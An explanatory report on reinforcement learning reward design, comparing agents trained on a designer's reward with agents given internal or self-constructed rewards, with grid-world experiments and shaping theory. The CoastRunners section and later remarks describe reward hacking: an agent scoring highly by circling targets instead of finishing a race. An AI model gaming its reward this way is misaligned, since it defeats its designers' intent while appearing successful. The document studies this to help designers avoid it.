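# Reinforcement learning agents that design their own reward compared with agents that optimise a given one, when the reward may be wrong

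## Background: what the designer wants, what the agent is told, and what it maximises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts on an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score, called the reward, as it can. Usually a human designer writes the reward and the agent learns directly from it. In a smaller body of work, a search program, a second learning process or the agent's own judgement constructs a different reward for the agent to learn from. Which arrangement serves the designer better depends on how capable the agent is and whether the designer's reward was right.

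### Learning from reward

At each step, the agent receives the state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each available action. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the simplest reward is +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one and 0 at all other times.

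An agent that looked only at the next reward would play terrible chess, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ below 1 and rewards of limited size, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. γ also determines how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 on the hundredth step adds 0.37 to the return when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.00003 when γ = 0.9, so in the second case the agent has almost no reason to work towards it.

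A policy π is judged by its expected return, J(π) = E[G | π], and learning is a search for a policy with high J. Some algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards, and choose actions that lead towards states of higher value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises J. Planning agents use a model of the environment to look some steps ahead. None of these methods changes the reward function. A learned value is a prediction of future reward, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues warn in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* against confusing value with reward, because an agent can revise its values throughout its life while its reward function stays the same.

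The same terms apply to training language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reward comes from a rule, such as a check on the final answer, or from another trained model.

All of this assumes that a designer's wishes can be expressed as one number per step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this assumption the "reward hypothesis", which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, proves that some kinds of task, including risk-averse ones, cannot be expressed by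 any single-number reward that depends only on the present situation. For such tasks, even a carefully designed reward of that form only approximates what the designer wants.

### Evaluation and guidance

A reward function normally has two uses, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call evaluation and guidance in *Strong Mitigation*. The designer uses it to judge how well the agent behaved (evaluation), and the learning algorithm uses it to choose the agent's next actions (guidance). The designer can also choose a separate function for each use.

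In chess, the reward given to a program can usefully differ from the designer's goal. A reward for winning arrives once per game, after dozens of moves, so it gives the program very little guidance. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that it might help to reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen as well. The designer would still judge the program by its wins, since a program can take a queen and lose the game. The designer's objective and the agent's can also differ in how they discount future reward. In their foraging experiments, Singh and colleagues judged a simulated animal by the total food it ate over its lifetime, with no discount, while the animal's learning algorithm discounted future reward at γ = 0.99.

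The *true objective* is what the designer wants, and it is the standard for judging behaviour even if the agent has no access to it. The *given reward* is the reward function the designer supplies. The *agent reward* is the reward function the agent maximises, whatever its source.

In ordinary practice, the agent's reward is the designer's reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, call this confounded reward and write it as R_I = R_E, where R_I is the agent's reward and R_E is the designer's objective reward. The alternative is an internal reward, which the designer deliberately allows to differ from R_E, as with the queen bonus. They call this step "breaking the confound". Someone then has to find a good R_I, and they argue that the extra work is justified because real learners have limited planning depth, memory and other resources.

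A given reward can also differ from the true objective by mistake, in which case it is misspecified. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing. The car then drives on the shoulder, because its reward does not penalise that. Sorg sets this problem aside and assumes that designers understand their own preferences; Bratman and colleagues likewise start from a known objective reward. Their results therefore concern the gap between the agent reward and a correct given reward, and do not cover what happens when the given reward is itself wrong.

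"Confounded" and "misspecified" describe different properties, and a reward can have both. This happens when a designer trains an agent directly on a bad reward and also judges the agent by that reward.

### A warning about the word "confounded"

In statistics, a confounder is a hidden variable that influences both a choice and its outcome, so the two are correlated in the data for reasons other than one causing the other. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses the word this way, for variables missing from a dataset that affected both the recorded action and the recorded reward. This usage is unrelated to the one concerning R_I = R_E, but both appear in papers on reward design.

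In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), for instance, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim want to extract a helpful extra reward from logs of earlier behaviour. Their example is a robot that walks down a hallway with small or big steps. When the robot is off balance, the step size that would steady it varies at random. The demonstrator who produced the log could respond to the required size, but the log does not record it. The robot's true best expected return is 5.5 from a stable posture and 5.0 from an unstable one. A standard estimate from a competent demonstrator's log gives 10 for both, so balance appears to have no value. From an incompetent demonstrator's log, the estimates are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, and an extra reward built on them would penalise the robot for regaining its balance. This is confounding in the statistical sense, but from here on this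 report uses the word only as Sorg, Singh and Lewis defined it.

### A boat race with the wrong reward

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by the AI company OpenAI in December 2016, gives a small example of misspecification. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and put the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

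The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

The true objective was to finish the race, but the given reward and the agent reward were both the game score. The agent learned successfully, in that it found a policy with a high return. The error was in assuming that maximising the score would mean finishing the race, and a stronger learner would have had no incentive to leave the lagoon.

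This kind of behaviour is usually called reward hacking, and researchers have since defined it formally in several ways. New examples keep appearing, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the typical result so far as benign but unintended. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers expect loopholes in most reward functions, and developers should not trust a new objective even after extensive testing.

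### Who does the designing

In the phrase "an agent that designs its own reward", "agent" can mean the learner or the larger machine or animal that contains it. Singh and colleagues separate the two. The learner's environment has an outer part, the world, and an inner part, which includes the critic, the component that computes the reward. An animal's reward signals all arise inside the animal, but it did not choose them, because evolution built the machinery that produces them. Similarly, an artificial agent can compute its reward internally while the learner has no means of editing that reward.

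The phrase covers three quite different procedures.

One is a search before the agent's life begins. Singh and colleagues ran a simulated learner through whole lifetimes under thousands of candidate reward functions and kept the function under which it ate the most. The learner plays no part in the design and starts life with the selected reward, much as an animal is born with a taste for sugar.

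Another approach has the agent itself search for a reward while it acts. An outer loop changes the agent reward, and an inner learner learns behaviour from the current version. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward this way from experience during the agent's lifetime. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extend the idea to agents whose policy is a neural network. The policy learns from the sum of the given reward and a learned bonus, while a separate update changes the bonus only in directions that should raise the given reward. Any such system needs a selection score, the measure used in the outer loop to compare agent rewards. Here that score is the return on the given reward, so the designer's function is still the only standard for evaluation, although it no longer provides all the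 guidance.

The remaining procedure turns the agent's own judgement of its work into a reward. It is now common enough with language models that Pan and colleagues treat "self-reward" as one of three main families of reward design, alongside rules and learned reward models. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The training procedure converts these assessments into numbers and adds them to the environment's reward, with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the stage of training. Intuitor, a 2025 method described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), uses the model's confidence in its own answer as the only reward, so training also rewards answers that are confidently wrong.

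### Four cases

Whether the given reward matches the true objective is independent of whether the agent maximises that reward or one it constructs itself, so there are four cases.

| | Agent optimises the given reward directly | Agent constructs its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Given reward is right** | A chess program that learns from wins and losses. Any shortfall comes from the limits of the learner. | A learned bonus or a searched reward helps a limited learner do better on the designer's own measure, as in the work of Singh and colleagues. |
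| **Given reward is wrong** | The CoastRunners boat. Better learning brings a higher score and no finished race. | The result depends on what the constructed reward has to answer to. |

In the bottom right-hand case, an agent that is free to depart from a bad reward does not necessarily depart from it in a good direction. Suppose Zheng and colleagues' method were running on CoastRunners, with the game score as its selection score. If it worked as intended, the outer loop would settle on whichever bonus got the boat into the lagoon sooner. The agent reward would differ from the given reward, but the behaviour would be the same or worse. A method built to help a weak learner cannot detect that the target is wrong, because it measures its results only against that target.

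To do better, the agent needs some evidence about the true objective beyond the literal reward it was given. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning updates wherever the given reward is likely to be far off, which requires some estimate of where that is. In 2016, OpenAI's researchers suggested training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward, which might prioritise finishing a race because that is usually the goal in racing games. They also warned that an agent that had learned from many racing games to treat leaving the road as a small penalty might apply the same penalty in a setting where leaving the road is a serious matter.

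## Why a limited learner can do better with a reward that is not the designer's

Even if the given reward is right, it can be a poor one to learn from. For example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, and there is food in cell 10. The designer's reward is 1 for reaching the food, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.99, so reaching the food sooner is worth more. The robot has a correct map but can plan only two steps ahead. Until it reaches cell 8, every plan it can consider earns 0, so it moves left or right at random and takes 74 steps on average to reach the food. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, the same robot reaches the food in 10 steps.

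The bonus makes up for the robot's lack of foresight. A robot that can plan without limit doesn't need the bonus and would do worse with it. From cell 9, taking the food earns 1.1 and ends the task, while moving back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever earns bonuses worth about 5.0 after discounting, so the far-sighted robot would never eat.

### The optimal reward problem

Which reward should a designer give to a particular learner? Singh and colleagues turned this question into an optimisation problem. With the letters changed slightly, to avoid clashes further on, it reads:

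R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of 𝔼[U(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨L(R), M⟩

- L is the learner, including its algorithm, its memory and settings such as planning depth. L(R) is that learner with R as its agent reward.
- M is an environment, drawn from a distribution P over the environments the learner might face.
- h is a history, the full record of observations and actions in one lifetime. ⟨L(R), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that L(R) produces in M.
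- U(h) is the designer's score for that history, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories.
- 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and R* is the candidate with the highest expected score.

A candidate gets no credit for resembling the designer's own reward. It counts only through the behaviour it produces in this learner.

The papers use different names for the same things. Singh and colleagues call the score fitness, and their "fitness-based reward" is the reward that adds up to fitness over a lifetime. Sorg and colleagues define an objective reward R_E and a rule for adding it up, and call the result the "objective return". In the dissertation, Sorg renames R_E as R_O and replaces the distribution P with a single environment. This is just as general, because a single environment can begin with a random draw that decides which of several worlds the agent is in.

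U can express some tasks that an ordinary reward function cannot. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider rankings of whole histories, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within thirty steps but also accepting a subgoal within twenty. Step-by-step rewards cannot reproduce every such ranking, but a score computed from the whole history can.

### Six agents and two results

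Sorg and colleagues separate the agent's reward from its other settings, θ. The designer's computer can run only the settings in the bounded set Θ. The unbounded set Θ̄ contains every possible way of mapping histories to actions. Combining these choices gives six agents, all judged by the designer's score.

| | Settings fixed in advance | Best settings in Θ | Best settings in Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
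| **Confounded reward, R_E** | A: conventional agent | B: best affordable agent that uses R_E | C: best possible agent that uses R_E |
| **Best reward in 𝓡** | D: conventional settings with the best reward for them | E: best affordable combination of reward and settings | F: best possible agent |

If 𝓡 contains R_E and Θ contains the fixed settings, three orderings follow:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E.

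Each move right or down in the table adds options to the search and removes none, so the best score cannot fall. Whether B or D scores higher depends on whether the designer gains more from tuning the settings or the reward in a given case.

The first basic result is that the best reward in a set 𝓡 is never worse than the confounded reward R_E, provided 𝓡 contains R_E. Let V(R) be the expected score of learner L under reward R. The best reward, R*, has the highest V in 𝓡 by definition, so V(R*) ≥ V(R_E). The argument assumes nothing about the learner, and Sorg notes that it holds even if the learner and the designer add up rewards differently.

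The guarantee concerns averages, so R* may do worse than R_E in some of the environments. It also applies only to the true maximiser. A practical search tests a limited number of candidates in a limited number of simulated lifetimes, and may pick one that did well by chance. The guarantee also doesn't account for the computation used by the search. Bratman and colleagues use the term strong mitigation for a gain that remains after that computation is counted.

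The second result is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a redesigned reward:

1. Whatever its reward, an agent amounts to some mapping from histories to actions. Let V̄ be the highest expected score that any such mapping achieves. Agent F cannot score more than V̄.
2. Θ̄ contains every mapping, so it includes an agent that maximises the objective return perfectly and scores V̄. Agent C is the best agent in Θ̄ that uses R_E, so it also scores V̄.
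3. Agent F therefore scores no more than agent C. The orderings already put C no higher than F, so the two are equal.

"Unbounded" here refers to computation. Agent C still has to explore, because it can act only on what it has observed. An agent with unlimited planning depth can still be bounded. In one of Singh and colleagues' foraging experiments, the agent had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but its model wrongly treated the current observation as a complete description of the world. With the fitness-based reward, it got stuck and rarely found food.

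The 2010 paper presents this second result as a conjecture about agents E and F, but the reason it gives, that an unbounded agent can already maximise the confounded return, applies to C and F. Sorg's dissertation states the result as a fact and correctly names C and F.

The 2010 paper takes its title from the conjecture that agent E does strictly better than agent B for many environments and many bounded sets Θ. The orderings show only that E does no worse. E cannot do strictly better in every case, because Θ may include settings that already produce the best behaviour. Sorg also concedes that the conjecture is not obvious, because a learner that is bad at maximising one reward will usually be bad at maximising others. The corridor shows how it can still be true. The near-sighted robot is also bad at maximising the bonus, since it misses the endless shuttling that would earn the most, but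 its two-step plans take it in the right direction.

Finding B and E exactly is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. Sorg argues that this is justified because one fixed choice of settings is itself a bounded set, so comparing A with D is a small case of comparing B with E. That is enough to show that strict gains exist, but how common they are is an empirical question.

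### Why the best reward depends on the learner

A designed reward gives no benefit to an unbounded agent, which does not need one, or to an agent that plans zero steps ahead, which acts at random under any reward. Sorg and colleagues expect the largest gains for agents between these two extremes.

The length of the learner's life is one of the limits that matter. Sorg built a small world with two foods. Worms are easy to find and worth little. Fish are worth far more, but the agent must first carry a worm to them without eating it. For lives too short for the agent to learn to fish, the best reward slightly favoured eating worms. For somewhat longer lives, in which the agent could learn to fish but would have little time left to benefit, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish. In these cases the designer, who valued fish more, got more of what they wanted from an agent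 with the reverse preference. For long lives, the best reward strongly favoured fish and penalised worms. More random exploration delayed the switch to favouring fish, because an agent that often acts at random is likely to eat the worm on the way.

The best reward can also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the learner starts by choosing actions at random and then always takes whichever has the highest reward. The first reward penalises the worst action and treats the others as equally good, so the learner stops taking the worst one. The next reward penalises the two worst, and so on, with each reward computed for the learner's current policy.

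At the extreme, this kind of reward design becomes programming. Sorg gives the example of a reward of 0 for the action the designer has in mind and −1 for any other. An agent that plans even one step ahead will follow the designer's policy exactly, whatever it believes about the environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this in their textbook, saying that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues, including Barto, still think this is good advice for people who write rewards by hand, but they found that an extensive search can find rewards that usefully encode prior knowledge. Sorg adds that a reward should carry over to new environments better than a fixed policy, because the agent uses its model of each environment to work out what to do there. The evidence offered for this comes from one pair of similar grid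 worlds.

### Potential-based shaping

In an earlier case similar to the shuttling robot, Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

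Extra reward of this kind, added to help the agent learn, is known as reward shaping. The slides present an earlier paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies a form of shaping that cannot cause this problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus to each move from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

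Over H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in between cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero as H grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus does not change the ranking of policies. Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary, apart from rescaling the reward. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition may make a worse policy look optimal.

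In the corridor, the designer could set Φ to a tenth of the cell number, and to 0 once the robot has eaten. Both robots would then walk straight to the food.

Shaping is safe, and Sorg shows that it is also sufficient for a planner whose only fault is a short horizon. The term γᴴΦ(s_H) stands in for everything beyond the horizon, and if Φ is the true optimal value of each state, it corrects the plan completely. But the correction depends only on where a plan starts and ends. Some planners estimate outcomes by random sampling and so make errors along the way. Correcting those errors may require treating two routes differently even though they start and end in the same place, which is possible with a general reward but not with a potential. Sorg demonstrates the difference in a marble maze and in the board game Othello.

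For many learning agents, the effect of shaping is also temporary. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a Q-learner that receives the shaping bonus with one that instead starts with Φ(s) added to its table. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts, so they always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically under the usual rules for choosing actions. Shaping therefore works like a good first guess, which later learning overwrites. Singh and colleagues object that such a guess does not help an agent that must keep exploring all its life, for example because its food keeps moving out of sight.

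### An evolutionary reading

Singh and colleagues first developed the framework to explain motivation in animals. Evolution is the outer loop, reproductive success is the score, and the reward is whatever an animal finds rewarding from birth.

Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which comes from a specific consequence such as food, from intrinsic motivation, which comes from the activity itself. In 1950 Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles for no external reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring just as it built in one for eating. Clark Hull's theory, which was influential when Harlow wrote, held instead that such activities become rewarding only by association with the relief of needs such as hunger. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association.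 The appeal of exploring also lasts, whereas a learned reward fades unless the original reward keeps accompanying it.

On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded activity leads to reproductive success. Sex is near the extrinsic end and childhood play near the intrinsic end, but even sex only predicts reproductive success. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion to the second basic result in 2006. An animal that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

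### What the outer loop has to know

A human designer has to supply a score for the outer loop, whereas natural selection needs no written score because animals that reproduce more leave more descendants. The optimal reward problem assumes that the outer loop can score every history by the true objective. The agent need not be able to compute that score, which may depend on things it cannot observe. Both basic results guarantee success only as measured by the score used in the search, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats an imperfect proxy as the normal case.

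Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer an unknown objective from behaviour. In its classical form, as Abel and colleagues describe it, the problem is to identify which reward function a demonstrator is optimising, often only up to a class of equivalent ones. In the optimal reward problem, the objective is already known and the task is to find a reward that produces good behaviour. A designer could use the first method to obtain an objective and then the second to train a limited learner on it. But a reward designed for a limited learner is poor evidence of what its designer wants. An observer who perfectly recovered the reward of Sorg's agent in its middle range of lifetimes would conclude that fish should be avoided, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

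## Grid-world experiments that compare the two rewards

The main evidence that a limited learner can benefit from an internal reward comes from small simulated worlds that researchers built in 2009 and 2010. They ran the same learner in each world under different rewards and compared the confounded reward with the best internal reward they could find. In nearly all of these worlds, the designer's score was the amount of food eaten. They used that score directly to search for the internal reward, so the true objective was known throughout.

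### Boxes of food

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a world of 36 squares, which Singh and colleagues studied further the next year. Walls divide it into four rooms, and two of the world's four corners have boxes. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, which is the only time the agent can eat. Then the box opens fully and the food escapes. At each later step, the box has a one in ten chance of closing again. The boxes stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners differ between lives.

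The agent used standard Q-learning. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate rewards, which depended on whether the agent had just eaten and whether each box was closed, half-open or open, but not on the agent's location. For each reward, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result, so the confounded reward also had tuned settings.

They also tuned the confounded reward, which has one value for eating and one for not eating. The best choice made hunger slightly negative. The Q-learner's estimates start close to zero, so its estimate for any action that doesn't lead to food soon falls below those for actions it hasn't tried, and it explores. When hunger was set to zero, this effect disappeared and the agent ate much less.

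In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best internal reward beat the best confounded reward in both. In the version with the late food, it had these values:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 |
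| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 |

The agent is always penalised for being hungry, but the penalty is smallest just after it has opened a box. It therefore spends the first half of its life finding and opening boxes, even though they are empty. When the food arrives, it immediately starts eating at a nearly constant rate, while the agent with the confounded reward still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

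The agent with the internal reward also learns to run back and forth between the two boxes, while the other mostly waits beside one. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box takes fewer than ten, so running back and forth usually works better. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability to produce this advantage, so the size of the gain partly reflects how they designed the grid world.

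With some of the candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open longer than with the winning reward, but they spent so much time opening boxes that they ate less. If the researchers had scored candidates by how long both boxes stayed open instead of by meals eaten, they would have selected one of these rewards.

The 2009 paper also describes a world with food in one corner and water in another. The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best confounded reward penalised thirst. The best results came when the reward for being both hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than for being hungry alone, and only a narrow range around that value gave any advantage. With larger penalties, agents avoided thirst but ate too little.

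### Planning depth

Sorg and colleagues used a smaller world to vary a single limit, the number of steps the agent can plan ahead. The world has nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that join at the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the whole world and learns a model of it from experience. Planning eight steps ahead is always enough to find a way to eat the worm.

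The candidate rewards had two parts:

R = β_E × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part, the recency feature, is 0 if the agent last took the action one step ago, 0.5 if two steps ago and 0.99 if a hundred steps ago. If β_c is positive, the agent earns reward for taking actions it has not taken lately. If β_c is 0 and β_E is 1, the reward is the confounded one.

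Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested each set in 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The internal reward did not help at depth 0, where the agent acts at random, or at depth 8 and above, where the confounded reward already produces the best possible behaviour. It helped most at middle depths, where in some cases an agent with the internal reward did as well as a confounded agent that could plan two steps further.

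The confounded agent wanders whenever the worm is beyond its planning range. With the recency feature, the agent moves through the corridors systematically until the worm comes within range.

### A worm the agent cannot see

In the next experiment, the agent can plan without limit but can no longer see the worm unless they are on the same square. Otherwise it observes only its own location and whether it is hungry. The designer still wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

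| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

The agent with the confounded reward pursues exactly what the designer wants, with no limit on how far ahead it can plan. Yet it eats fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, about 1/700 as many as an agent that acts at random.

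The fault lies in how the agent models the world. It counts how often each action in each observed situation has led to each outcome, and treats those counts as probabilities. This fails because its observations describe the world incompletely, leaving out where it has already looked.

Suppose the agent finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model now predicts that going there leads to food. Once the agent eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other corridors and stays there until eaten, so the top corridor is the only one certain to be empty. The agent goes back anyway. Each failure lowers its estimate, but after one success and 99 failures the model still predicts a 1 in 100 chance of finding food. The agent has never found food in the other corridors, and its model predicts that untried actions have no effect, so it keeps returning to the top one. The random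 agent has no such expectation and eventually wanders into the corridor with the worm.

The best internal reward weighted eating at 0.147 and recency at 0.989. Only the ratio of the weights affects behaviour, so the search needed to consider only pairs whose squares add up to 1. The agent's model still predicts food where there is none, but each time the agent revisits the empty corridor, the reward for going there falls and the reward for going elsewhere grows. Sorg explains that recency needs a large weight because it has to overcome the false expectation of food as well as encourage exploration. Eating still needs some weight, or the agent would eat a worm only when it had not tried eating lately.

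The unbounded agent in the table keeps an updated estimate of where the worm is, based on the places it has searched since its last meal. This fixes the fault directly but takes more computation, because the agent has to plan over its possible beliefs as well as its possible locations. The agent with the internal reward scores about 65 percent as much as the unbounded agent, with no change to its model.

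Potential-based shaping would not have helped the agent, because it would have left the best plan under the faulty model unchanged, and the agent gets stuck by following that plan. Singh and colleagues make this point about their own version of the experiment, in which each agent lived for 10,000 steps. Their agents ate an average of 1.1 worms with the confounded reward, 60.5 with random actions and 408.7 with the best internal reward. The last figure is about 0.041 worms per step, well below the 0.0745 in the longer runs, and neither paper explains the difference.

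The conventional agent always takes the action that looks best and chooses at random only to break ties, whereas many practical learners also take an occasional random action. A few random actions might have got it out of the empty corridor, but the 2010 experiments did not test this. The result therefore shows how badly a learner with a faulty model can perform even with a correct reward, but it probably overstates how much a designer would gain over ordinary practice.

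### Places the model gets wrong

Recency helps an agent that has to keep searching. In two other worlds, the solution was instead to keep the agent away from a place it could not understand.

In Dark Room, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners. The shortest path between them crosses a dark room two squares long, and the agent's location sensor gives the same reading on both squares. The model therefore treats the two squares as one place and predicts that the agent could leave the room at either end. With the confounded reward, the agent repeatedly enters the room and leaves on the same side, as if it might come out on the other.

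In Windy, a giant fan in the bottom middle square always blows away from the worm. An agent on that square has a 95 percent chance of moving away from the worm, whatever it tries to do. The model assumes that the worm's position has no effect on the agent's next location, so it cannot represent the wind correctly. With the confounded reward, the agent tries to force its way past the fan, although walking round it would be quicker.

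Sorg and colleagues gave the search a new feature that measures recent errors in the model. The feature must distinguish a wrong model from a world that is merely unpredictable, so both worlds include random slips. Suppose the model correctly gives a slip a probability of 0.1. When a slip happens, the error is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9; otherwise it is −0.1. One error of 0.9 and nine of −0.1 cancel out, so a running average stays near zero. If the model is wrong, the errors can all have the same sign for a while, which moves the average away from zero. The feature squares these running averages so that errors in either direction count.

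Every learned model is inaccurate at first, so an agent that only avoided model errors might never learn one. The search therefore also included a novelty bonus, which shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same situation. The best reward for Dark Room had weights of 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. The best for Windy had weights of 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048. Sorg and colleagues tested both rewards, and a rounded version with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, in both worlds.

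| Reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Confounded | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult place | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The internal rewards made the agent take the long way round, and it scored close to the best possible by that route. In Dark Room, Sorg expects that an agent able to keep track of its position in the dark would cross the room, so the score in the last row is not the upper limit.

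Swapping the rewards between the two worlds made little difference. The reward found for Windy did as well in Dark Room as Dark Room's own, and the reward found for Dark Room did about 3 percent worse in Windy than Windy's own. Rounding the weights did no harm either, so their exact values mattered much less here than the thirst penalty did in the earlier world. But the agent is the same in both worlds, and the solution in both is to avoid one difficult place. A world where the agent had to pass through the difficult place would be a harder test.

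A penalty for model error is nearly the reverse of curiosity. Sorg describes earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewarded agents for reducing the errors in their models. That makes sense if more experience will improve the model. More experience will not help in the dark room, because the agent cannot distinguish the two squares from its observations, however often it visits them.

### A task the researchers did not build

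Sorg and colleagues built each of their foraging worlds to reveal a particular limit, and chose reward features they expected to help with it. Their fifth experiment instead used an existing task, Acrobot, exactly as Sutton and Barto's textbook specifies it. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply force only at the joint in the middle, and has to swing the tip up to a line above the fixed joint in as few steps as possible. The designer's reward is −1 per step, and the score is the total over 50 attempts.

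This agent was a Q-learner that did not plan, and it was limited by how it stored its estimates. Acrobot's state is two angles and two speeds, which vary continuously, so no table can list every state. The learner used coarse coding, which divides each measurement into k bins and shares what it learns among states that fall in the same bins. Fewer bins let it generalise faster but group together states that differ in ways that matter, and the best k is not obvious in advance.

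The search could add a reward for the height of the tip, h, which runs from −1 to 1, with the finishing line at 0.5. The best reward it found was roughly h − 0.1 per step, whatever the number of bins. This beat the designer's reward at every resolution except the coarsest, k = 2, where the stored estimates were too crude for the agent to use height. From many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than changing k would have.

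This extends the result to a different kind of learner and a task from outside the group, although tip height gives the learner a hint about this task and recency does not. The reward is also safe only because the learner is limited. Between heights of 0.1 and 0.5, h − 0.1 is positive, so an agent skilled enough to hold the tip there would get more reward by never finishing.

### The cost of the search

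None of these comparisons includes the steps spent searching for the internal reward. Singh and colleagues searched over 54,000 rewards. Testing each for a single life of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps, and they averaged over many lives. An agent with the confounded reward had one life to learn in. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that with enough time in an unchanging world, a reward only for eating would lead a suitable learner to the best policy. Their case for the internal reward is based on how much the agent eats over its whole life, including while it is learning.

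Bratman and colleagues call this kind of result weak mitigation, because it shows only that a better reward exists. They note that it can still be useful in practice if the designer uses the reward for long enough to justify the search. For example, the Boxes reward works across all six arrangements of the boxes, so many short-lived agents could share it.

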